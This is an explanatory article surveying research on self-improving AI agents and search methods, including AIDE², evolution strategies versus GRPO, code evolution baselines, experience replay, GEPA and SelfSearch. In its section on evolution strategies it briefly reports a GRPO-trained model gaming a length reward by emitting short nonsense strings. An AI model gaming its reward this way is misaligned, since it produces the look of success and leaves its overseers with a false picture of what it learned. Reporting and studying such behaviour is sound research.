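The Darwin Gödel Machine can improve its ability to improve itself only indirectly. An agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at editing itself, but the code that diagnoses failures and chooses parents never changes. HyperAgents, a 2026 system from a team that included Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets agents edit the code that proposes changes as well. This removes the need to assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at improving itself.

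Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement divides the work into three layers, which all use the same unchanging language model. The bottom layer is a harness that plays text-based games. The middle layer, called the evolver, rewrites the harness and tests the results. The top layer rewrites the evolver's strategy, including how it picks a starting version and which versions it keeps. The code that runs the top layer is frozen, so the system can't damage the part that all other changes depend on.

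Zhou let the model use extended reasoning when rewriting code but not when playing. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, a game about following simple instructions, and by 33.0 in Crafter, a survival game. The harness didn't improve in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Zhou attributes this to the model's limits and a lack of useful feedback, since a system can't select better versions if all of them fail.

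These figures compare the evolved harnesses with the original ones, so they combine the effects of the middle and top layers. Measuring the top layer's contribution separately would require running the system again with the evolver's strategy fixed.

### Ninety-nine proposals from a fixed improver

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, modifies agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to score it, then edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness.

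The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop grades its final solutions on data the agent never sees. The system accepts a rewrite only if its average grade across all tasks is higher than the best so far. Because every version has the same budget, a rewrite can't score higher just by using more computation, as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could.

In the main run, which lasted eight days, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs also produced improvements, but they accepted only two and four proposals.

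Before one major change, the agent always refined its best solution. It now switches among five strategies, such as cautious refinement and aggressive rewriting, and regularly tries a different one on the best solution so far. Other accepted changes shortened the agent's memory of earlier attempts. Many of the rejected proposals also resembled established search methods, including separate populations that exchange members and rules for when to restart the search. The outer loop was clearly drawing on existing knowledge, but most of its proposals failed.

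Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
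| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, which is good evidence that the rewrites were generally useful. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. The two are nearly tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. The final agent has a clear lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the simple starting agent. Its lead in weather forecasting is large but comes from three runs of a single task.

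Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the one that the next step edits. However, the human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout the main run, and the improved agent did none of the editing. The results therefore show how much a fixed improver can achieve by making informed proposals, and they don't depend on self-modification.

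### Whether a better agent is a better improver

Luo and colleagues count improvement as compounding only if the improver uses its own gains and what the system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better. The shape of a progress curve can't establish either condition. If an improver became twice as good while the remaining improvements became twice as hard to find, progress would continue at the same steady rate as with a fixed improver on a problem that never gets harder.

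To compare an old improver with a new one, researchers can give both the same starting point and see which makes faster progress. Srikanth and colleagues did this in what they call an ignition test. They started six new runs of 50 steps from the agent that the main run had produced by step 47. In three of them, the human-built agent ran the outer loop, as it had in the main run. In the other three, the step-47 agent ran the outer loop, so it began by editing a copy of its own code.

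The runs led by the improved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the human-built agent with 0.782. The difference of 0.002 is about a fifth of the average gain from an accepted change in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because the results varied too much between runs. If the final grades in each group had a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.008, so even a real advantage as large as one typical accepted change would be hard to detect. Halving that error would take 12 runs per group instead of three.

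Final grades may also be the wrong measure. The main run ended at 0.778, very close to both averages in the ignition test, so all the runs may have been approaching the limit of what changes to the harness can achieve on these tasks. If so, a faster improver would reach the limit sooner but finish no higher. The improved agent's average reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, and the human-built agent's after roughly 40. With three runs per group, this is weak evidence, but a larger test could measure how many steps each agent needs to reach a chosen grade.

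The human-built agent, the product of two years of engineering, was also a demanding standard. Even if the step-47 agent only equals it at improving other agents, it may well be better at this than the much simpler program it descends from. A third group of runs led by that original program would show whether the accepted changes had improved this ability.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with a control in which the original agent made every modification. Self-modification appeared to help, but the gains may not have compounded. The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so a better editing tool, found early, could have improved every later edit without leading to any further gains in the improver.

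To distinguish a single upgrade from compounding gains, an experimenter could save the improver after 20, 40 and 60 iterations, start each version from the same agent and give each the same budget. If gains compound, each version would make faster progress than the one before, whereas after a single upgrade the later versions would perform about equally well. Luo and colleagues, who found no robotics study that had isolated the gains from recursion, propose a two-round experiment on the same question for robots.

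## Experiments that pit random variation against informed methods

None of the self-editing agents was tested against a control that made random edits. That control would be easy to beat, because random edits usually break a program. A neural network's weights, by contrast, are numbers, and changing them all slightly usually leaves the network working. The strongest experimental evidence for blind variation comes from experiments that improve large language models by adding random noise to their weights.

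### Noise, scores and a weighted average

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion of them. In each iteration, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a set of questions. It then updates the original model:

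new weights = old weights + α × average of (*z* × noise).

Here α sets the step size, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a copy's score exceeds the average. If three copies score 40, 50 and 60 percent, their *z* values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the model moves toward the third copy and away from the first.

The noise is blind because reversing the scores would reverse the next step but leave the copies unchanged. The improver also stays fixed, because the noise level and the update formula don't change during a run.

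Researchers usually train language models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. The answers are partly random, but the gradient gives a direction in which to change every weight at once. PPO is an older method of the same kind.

### Why theory predicted failure

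In a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length along any useful direction. That is a tenth with 100 weights and about 1 part in 84,000 with 7 billion. Averaging over 30 copies improves the ratio of useful to irrelevant movement to about 1 in 15,000. The program would need about as many copies as there are weights to make useful and irrelevant movement equal.

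*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this geometry that direct search over all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" in large language models. Its method searches a much smaller space, built from directions that reduce the model's error. Qiu and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vemula and others in which the effort of searching over weights grows with the square of their number, so a thousand times as many weights would require a million times the effort. Earlier evolution strategies already used thousands of copies for networks of a few million weights or fewer.

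### Results on language models

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues chose the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model.

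In a second task, which rewarded short answers, the evolution strategy gave more consistent results than GRPO across four runs. The model trained with GRPO sometimes earned reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, though a stronger penalty for departing from the original model prevented this.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues did not reproduce the evolution strategy's lead over GRPO in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). They used the same evolution strategy, also with 30 copies, but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tasks. Both teams tested two of the same models on Countdown. The table shows the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO versions.

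| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The studies differ mostly in their GRPO scores. In the second study, GRPO scores 42 points higher for Qwen and 23 points higher for Llama, while the evolution strategy scores 16 points higher on one model and 2 points lower on the other. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead may therefore reflect a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned it. Abdi and colleagues report peak validation scores, which could account for part of the increase. Outside the Llama result on Countdown, the methods score within about 4 points of each other, which is still remarkable for a search that never calculates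 a gradient.

The evolution strategy also damaged older abilities. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell about 10 percent below its best level, while with GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that nobody has yet established that moving the weights farther causes forgetting.

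Other researchers have tried much larger populations. Storing and multiplying separate noise for every copy takes a lot of memory and time, so Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, built the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest version, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method, EGGROLL, made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations, and they report that it is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified model, the shortcut makes updates only 0.098 percent more variable at a width of 4,096. Their variant, which tests each noise direction once instead of twice, beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings with equal training time.

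Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. Their model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). The networks had different designs and stored their weights in different number formats, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Training from scratch required large populations, which suggests that 30 copies can be enough for a pretrained model only because it has already learned so much.

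### How a model improves when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 randomly altered copies of it per iteration. Partway through training, almost every copy scored worse than the original, yet the model kept improving. The (1+1) EA would have rejected nearly all of those copies and made almost no progress.

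In billions of dimensions, random noise has almost the same length every time, so it does a similar amount of general damage to every copy. The remaining differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Averaging preserves the useful direction and cancels much of the rest. In a mathematical model of the process, the expected gain from one update is roughly

gain = *A* − *B*/*N*,

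where *A* is the benefit of the useful movement, *B* is the harm that the irrelevant movement would do without averaging, and *N* is the number of copies. Suppose *A* is 1 point and *B* is 3. With 3 copies the gain is zero, with 30 it is 0.9 points, and with 300 it is 0.99. The last step takes ten times as many tests for a tenth more progress. In the Sudoku experiments, the gain leveled off at about 30 copies.

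*Hyper-ES* is right about the direction of the updates. For every unit of useful movement, a 7-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. But most of those directions barely affect performance on the task, so moving in them does little harm. Each iteration's thirty scores on 800 questions contain fewer than 300 bits of information, so 500 iterations provide fewer than 150,000 bits. That is far too little to specify 7 billion weights, so the search can succeed only if most of them don't need particular new values.

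Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model a short distance toward the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging them all. It still improved, but much less. With less noise, more copies beat the original, but training was slower because the real differences between copies were too small to distinguish from erratic changes in the measured score.

Thirty copies are not always needed, however. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work succeeded with a single pair of copies when they were scored on how well they predicted text, while right-or-wrong scoring seemed to need about 30. It traces failures in small populations to the way the program standardizes scores. With two copies, the *z* values are always −1 and 1, so a lead of one lucky answer counts as much as a lead of a hundred answers.

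### Are good models dense around the starting weights?

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) propose that pretraining gives a large model weights close to those of many models that are better at particular tasks. They measured the share of random perturbations that raised a model's score by a given margin. In the Qwen2.5 family, tested at up to 32 billion weights, this share increased with model size. Perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

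If good models are that common, random guessing should find one. Gan and Isola created up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy. But running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation for every later answer, while some of the PPO and GRPO results came from a single answer.

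An independent check in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives weaker support. It tested 300 perturbed copies of each of 18 models on a set of school mathematics problems, then retested each model's 20 best copies on another set. For 12 of the models, at least some of these copies still beat the original, but on average only about a fifth of the selected copies did.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains from guessing but questioned the explanation. A language model scores every possible word before choosing one. Dufour and colleagues left the weights alone and made each variant by adding a fixed set of random amounts to those scores, so that it favored certain words throughout. They selected the best variants and let them vote, as before. On a set of competition mathematics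 problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the same number of weight perturbations. In a larger comparison with equal numbers of variants, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 cases, and each did better in three of the other six.

Guessing can therefore work without specialist models near the starting weights, though they may exist. It may even work without perturbations. On Countdown, a vote among ordinary answers from the unchanged model scored 92.1 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for 50 perturbed models chosen from 5,000. Selecting good variants helped more with weaker models.

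Voting can't explain the evolution strategy's gains, because the method produces a single model that answers on its own. Its early progress could still come from good models that lie close to the original. Dailey and colleagues found that a substantial share of the randomly altered copies beat the original at the start of training. Later, almost none did, and the model was improving through averaging alone.

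### Random search as a control for architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. Researchers in the field had come to distrust comparisons without a random control. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar ran random search over the same kinds of design that more elaborate methods searched. Random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on standard tests of image classification and language modeling. Much of the apparent benefit of automated search had come from the search space, because people had already restricted it to designs that were likely to work. Even a random choice from it was often good.

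### Code evolution against repeated sampling

The same doubt applies to code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs from an archive. These systems use score and variety to choose which programs to show the model, and some have dozens of settings. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares several of them with two simple methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, shows the model a few randomly chosen programs from it that ran successfully, with their scores, and asks for another. Neither method favors high-scoring programs until it picks the final winner.

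| Task | Budget for each method | Elaborate system | Independent samples matched or beat it | Successive batches matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning contests | 24 hours per contest | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

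Independent sampling did poorly in the machine-learning contests, even after the researchers added a step that debugged each program until it ran. Building on earlier programs evidently helps in these contests, but using scores to choose which programs to build on seems to add little at these budgets. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, removing selection by score eliminated most of the gains over a run of 80 iterations.

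Gideoni and colleagues also tested systems that design harnesses for answering competition mathematics questions. ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling produced harnesses that did equally well when retested. Both did worse than a human-written harness that queries the model several times and takes the most common answer.

As in architecture search, the search space mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower values are better, every method improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the systems could have rewritten the problem themselves.

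Expert advice in the prompt can also distort a comparison. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three without it. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for large projects. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, and 20 dollars may be too little for an elaborate system to be useful. On a sphere-packing problem in 11 dimensions, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reached 593, while ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached between 402 and 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, in experiments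 that each cost hundreds of dollars.

Repeated sampling from a language model is simple but not blind, so both sides of the comparison make informed proposals with a fixed improver. The results are therefore not evidence in favor of blind variation. They show that elaborate methods for choosing and combining programs may add little to those proposals, but they do not show how random edits would have performed.

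### What a fair comparison holds constant

A comparison between search methods is fair if they have the same starting point, search space, evaluator and total budget. The budget should include the resources needed to choose each method's settings and to use its results. Researchers who want to study one of these conditions, as Dufour and colleagues did with the search space, should change only that one.

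| Comparison | Start, search space and evaluator | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy and GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Same | Equal numbers of evaluations, but tuning excluded |
| Evolution strategy and GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Same | Similar on most tasks, but tuning excluded |
| Guessing and reinforcement learning, Gan and Isola | Same start and tasks, but guessing keeps many models | Equal training compute, but 50 times as much per answer |
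| Noise in weights and in word scores, Dufour and colleagues | Only the search space differs | Equal numbers of variants and votes in the matched tests |
| Code evolution and sampling on mathematics, Gideoni and colleagues | Nearly the same, with different mixes of Gemini models | Equal spending, but tuning excluded |
| Code evolution and sampling on harnesses, Gideoni and colleagues | Same test questions, but different models making proposals | From 50 to about 90 evaluations |

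None of these studies fully meets the standard. The tests of code evolution on mathematics come close, although the researchers adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings beforehand because its defaults were not competitive. Real and colleagues handled tuning better by counting it toward the budget when they tested their evolved learning programs.

Leaving out tuning time can reverse a result. Suppose GRPO reaches a target score in 100 hours with the right settings, but finding them takes nine runs of that length, including the successful one. The evolution strategy takes 300 hours and works with settings from an earlier project. GRPO is three times as fast if the right settings for both are already known, but on a new model it takes 900 hours, three times as long as the evolution strategy.

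## Using stored records of earlier attempts

An evolution strategy uses the scores of its noisy copies for one update and then discards them. Most evolutionary algorithms likewise keep no record of the children they reject. Without a record of earlier failures to guide new draws, a blind search may test the same failure many times.

Even a simple record saves some tests. Someone who guesses a three-digit lock combination at random needs 1,000 tries on average, while someone who crosses off each failed number needs about 500. A record can't save more than that on a lock, because a failure doesn't help in choosing among the untried numbers. In most other problems a failure does provide information about untried candidates, and the saving depends on how much of that information the record keeps and whether the improver can use it.

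### Training on the same experience many times

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Some methods learn only from what the current policy has just done. Luo and colleagues explain that off-policy methods can also learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy or by other sources. These methods store the experience in a replay buffer, where each record typically contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. Training repeatedly on these records is called experience replay.

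Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of five steps and is rewarded only for the last step. A common learning rule sets the value of each position to the reward for the next step plus the value of the position it leads to. On the first walk, only the last position gains any value, because every earlier position leads to one whose value is still zero. The robot has to walk the corridor five times before the value reaches the start, unless it stores a record of each step in a buffer. Then it can walk once, and the program can go through the five records five times, or once if it works backwards from the last record.

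How many times a program uses each record depends on how often it trains and how many records it draws each time. If it makes one update for every four new steps and draws 32 records for each update, it uses each record eight times on average. Reusing records matters most for robots, because each new trial takes time and supervision, wears out the hardware and requires someone or something to reset the scene. Replaying data from earlier tasks is also a common way to keep a program from forgetting them.

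### Scoring a policy that has never run

Records can also help a program judge a new policy before trying it. The standard method, importance weighting, corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions in the log:

estimated value = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ*)/μ(*aᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*.

Here *n* is the number of logged trials, *aᵢ* is the action in trial *i* and *rᵢ* is its reward. The old policy chose that action with probability μ(*aᵢ*), and the new one would choose it with probability π(*aᵢ*). If the choice depends on the situation, both probabilities are for the situation in that trial. A trial counts as more than one if the new policy is more likely than the old one to choose its action, and as less than one if it is less likely.

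Suppose a delivery program has sent 1,000 vans, each along route A or route B. The reward is 1 if the van arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The new policy would use route B much more often.

| Route | Old probability | New probability | Weight | On time | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 450 of 900 | 100 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 70 of 100 | 560 |

The weighted total is 660, so we can estimate without any new deliveries that about 66 percent of vans should be on time under the new policy, compared with 52 percent under the old one.

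However, this estimate is much less precise than a real test because it depends mostly on 100 vans. Its standard error is about 6 points, compared with 1.5 points if 1,000 vans were sent under the new policy. Sending about 55 vans under the new policy would give the same precision as the whole log. If the old policy had used route B only 1 percent of the time, the log would contain about ten such deliveries, each with a weight of 80, and a single late van among them would change the estimate by 8 points. If the old policy had never used route B, the log would contain no information about that route.

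The problem gets worse when an attempt consists of many actions, because their weights multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the new one always chooses the first. In a ten-step task, only one logged attempt in 1,024 matches what the new policy would do. That attempt gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so a log of 1,000 attempts contains about one useful record. The reinforcement-learning method PPO uses the same ratio to train on each batch of answers several times. It removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1, which keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the batch.

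Importance weighting works well for small adjustments but poorly for agents that rewrite their own code. An agent that has just gained a new editing tool will use it constantly, but the old agent never used it, so the records contain no examples to reweight. One alternative is to build a simulation from the stored records, as Dream-RSI does. Another is to look for the reasons past attempts failed.

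### Lenat's plausible mutations

A program that finds a pattern in its past results can turn that pattern into a rule for making proposals. Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, first described this idea in terms of biology. His 1978 essay *The Plausible Mutation of DNA*, also known as *The Heuristics of Nature*, suggests that evolution may no longer depend on random mutation alone. If DNA contained rules drawn from the results of past mutations, new mutations could be plausible instead of random.

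As an account of biology, this was speculation. An organism that dies young leaves no descendants, so no lineage inherits a record of failed mutations. Rules for better mutation could still spread if lineages that happened to have them produced fitter offspring, which is how good mutation rates spread under self-adaptation. But evolution would have to discover those rules by trial and error, and the fact that it could doesn't show that it has.

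A program can store its failures as easily as its successes and use both to choose what to try next. Suppose an improver has made 40 edits to a route planner. None of the 20 edits to the depot schedule helped, but 6 of the 20 edits to the distance calculations did. A rule to edit only the distance calculations would raise the success rate from 15 to 30 percent and halve the number of tests per improvement. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* calls such rules of thumb "compiled hindsight".

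Lessons from earlier attempts in one area may be of little use in another. Lenat's program AM explored mathematics, using heuristics to propose and judge new concepts. In his paper on EURISKO, a later program, Lenat attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. He built EURISKO to try to solve that problem.

### What GEPA learns from a full trace

Language models can now find such rules by reading the records. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves the prompts, or written instructions, of programs built on language models. It stores traces of the model's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. It also stores text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages, which most methods reduce to a single score.

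In each round, GEPA picks a set of prompts from its pool and runs the program on a few training tasks. A language model reads the traces and scores, works out which instruction probably caused the failures and rewrites it. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set. The rewriting procedure stays the same throughout, so GEPA is a fixed improver, though its proposals are well informed.

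Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, which learns only from scores. Both started from the same small model, Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 trials for each task.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | Trials used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
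| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks and used between a third and a thirteenth as many trials. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer trials is based only on the 678 trials GEPA had used on IFBench when it found its best prompt, although no one could have known at that point that later trials wouldn't find a better one.

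GEPA used most of its trials for validation, which served only to choose among prompts. It found its best prompts with just 79 to 737 trials on training tasks. Reading traces therefore seems to reduce the tests needed to find a promising change much more than the tests needed to confirm that it works.

The comparison counts only trials, so it leaves out the computation a model uses to read long traces. GRPO's results may also be weak. On IFBench it finished below its starting score after 24,000 trials, and in the experiments on evolution strategies, GRPO scores varied widely between research teams. But Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that adjusts all the weights instead of a small added set, and got a similar result.

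GEPA's advantage also depends on recording every prompt's score on each validation task, not just its average. Prompts that lead on at least one task can become parents, unless another prompt makes them redundant, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. In tests on four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always building on the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1. Both versions read the traces, so about half of the gain came from keeping prompts that did best on particular tasks but had lower averages. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has a similar purpose, since it keeps weaker agents as possible parents.

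### Learning from self-modification without scores

Unlike GEPA, which needs an evaluator in every round, *SelfSearch* lets an agent rewrite its own code for ten generations without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) based its starting agent on the one from the Darwin Gödel Machine. They hypothesized that editing an agent takes the same skills as other programming work, so the difficulties an agent meets while editing itself should point to improvements that help elsewhere.

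The system stores a record of each self-modification, including the agent's reasoning, tool use, outcomes and resulting code changes. Two lines of agents develop in parallel, one instructed to build missing tools and the other to get better at changing their approach. In each generation, both agents read the two records from the previous generation, then edit copies of themselves. The edited copies make the next edits whether or not they are better than the old ones, though agents can still run local checks on their code.

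In one case, an agent in one lineage wrote a search tool that shortened long lines by keeping only the beginning and end, which could hide a match in the middle. In the next generation, the agent in the other lineage read the record and changed the tool to center each excerpt on the match. A generation later, the agent in the first lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. The fault might have lowered a benchmark score slightly, but the cause wouldn't have been clear from the score.

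Yang and colleagues ran the search once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models. In both settings, the average score of the two final agents was higher than the starting agent's score on all three benchmarks. The largest individual gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where one GPT agent rose from 43.8 to 55.1 percent, while the other reached only 44.9 percent.

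They also repeated the search without the records, and again with the starting agent making every edit. The table shows the average score of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixed improver, with records | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Removing the records lowered the average by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. Keeping the improver fixed lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points. The full system scored higher in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. With two agents attempting 120 tasks each, the system with records solved 5 more tasks out of 240 with GPT and 7 more with DeepSeek. Each average has a standard error of 2 to 3 points if the attempts are independent, and repeating the search with the same settings might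 give different results. The results are weak evidence that records help, and the evidence for self-modification is equally weak.

The savings in search costs are clearer. Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that tested each of ten revisions on ten SWE-bench tasks.

| Search | Cost with GPT-5.6 | Cost with DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always edits the latest agent, with tests | $12.35 | $8.59 |
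| Chooses parents from an archive, with tests | $7.53 | $7.90 |
| SelfSearch, both lines | $6.52 | $4.03 |

SelfSearch produced agents that were roughly as good as those from the other two searches. However, its costs don't include the testing needed to find out which of its agents to use. With DeepSeek, one final agent scored 73.3 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual and the other scored 66.7, slightly below the starting agent's 68.3.

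### The memory that AIDE² built for itself

A record can contain useful information but be too long to use. In AIDE², the system that rewrites research agents, the starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into every prompt. If each attempt adds 2,000 characters, the hundredth prompt contains 200,000 characters, and the 100 prompts together contain about 10 million. If each prompt instead contained a summary fixed at 4,000 characters, the total would be 400,000.

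The rewritten agent uses a short summary of the original code and the most recent attempts. Srikanth and colleagues also describe its separate memory for failures. The agent adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts, but only when at least 15 percent of its attempts contain bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench, over 40 times smaller on WeatherBench 2 and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. They were between 2.6 and 14 times smaller than those of the agent Weco's engineers built.

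Shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts when the budget is fixed in dollars. They also prevent a run from ending early. The starting agent's prompts grew past the language model's input limit in 5 runs on FML-Bench and in 48 larger-budget runs on ALE-Bench. None of the later agents had this problem.

The experiments don't show how much of the agent's improvement came from its memory, because its search strategy changed as well. FML-Bench offers partial evidence. Its runs were limited to 100 steps instead of by cost, so shorter prompts couldn't allow extra attempts. The final agent still scored about 5 points higher than the starting agent, and only 5 of the starting agent's 54 runs ended early. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better use of each step, either because of the new search strategy or because the model worked better with less text. Leaving out most of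 the history at least didn't prevent a large improvement.

### When history misleads

When a system changes itself, its records go out of date. An agent that can only overwrite whole files may record that edits to large files usually fail. Once it has a tool for changing single lines, that lesson is wrong, but an agent that relies on it will keep avoiding large files. Changes in the environment can also make records out of date. In the catching game with reversed controls, DQN recovered much faster after Luo emptied its store of old experience. Robots face this problem constantly because their grippers wear and their sensors drift.

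Some lessons keep most of their benefit when a different system uses them. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had derived from Qwen3 8B's attempts and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts derived from its own attempts. Those prompts mostly describe how to do the task, which was the same for both models. A lesson about a system's own weaknesses would probably help another system less.

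Records also overrepresent whatever the system already does. A robot that is good at grasping cups will fill its buffer with cups, and it won't learn to grasp keys from more of the same data. Luo and colleagues cite work by Mirchandani and others finding that adding data from a robot's own practice often brings modest gains that level off, and can make the robot worse. In SelfSearch, the records contain only self-modification, and the changes came to reflect this. From the sixth generation on, the GPT agents worked almost entirely on tools for searching and reading records. The text search tool was useful on 8.6 percent of the 269 later benchmark tasks, and the agents never used their specialized record reader on them.

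Noisy tests can add false lessons to the record. Suppose an edit raises an agent's true success rate from 50 to 60 percent, and the system tests the edited agent on ten tasks. About 17 percent of the time, the agent will solve four or fewer, which looks worse than the original. If the record then lists the edit as a failure, an improver that relies on the record won't propose it again. A blind search keeps no record of the failure, so it may eventually try the edit again.

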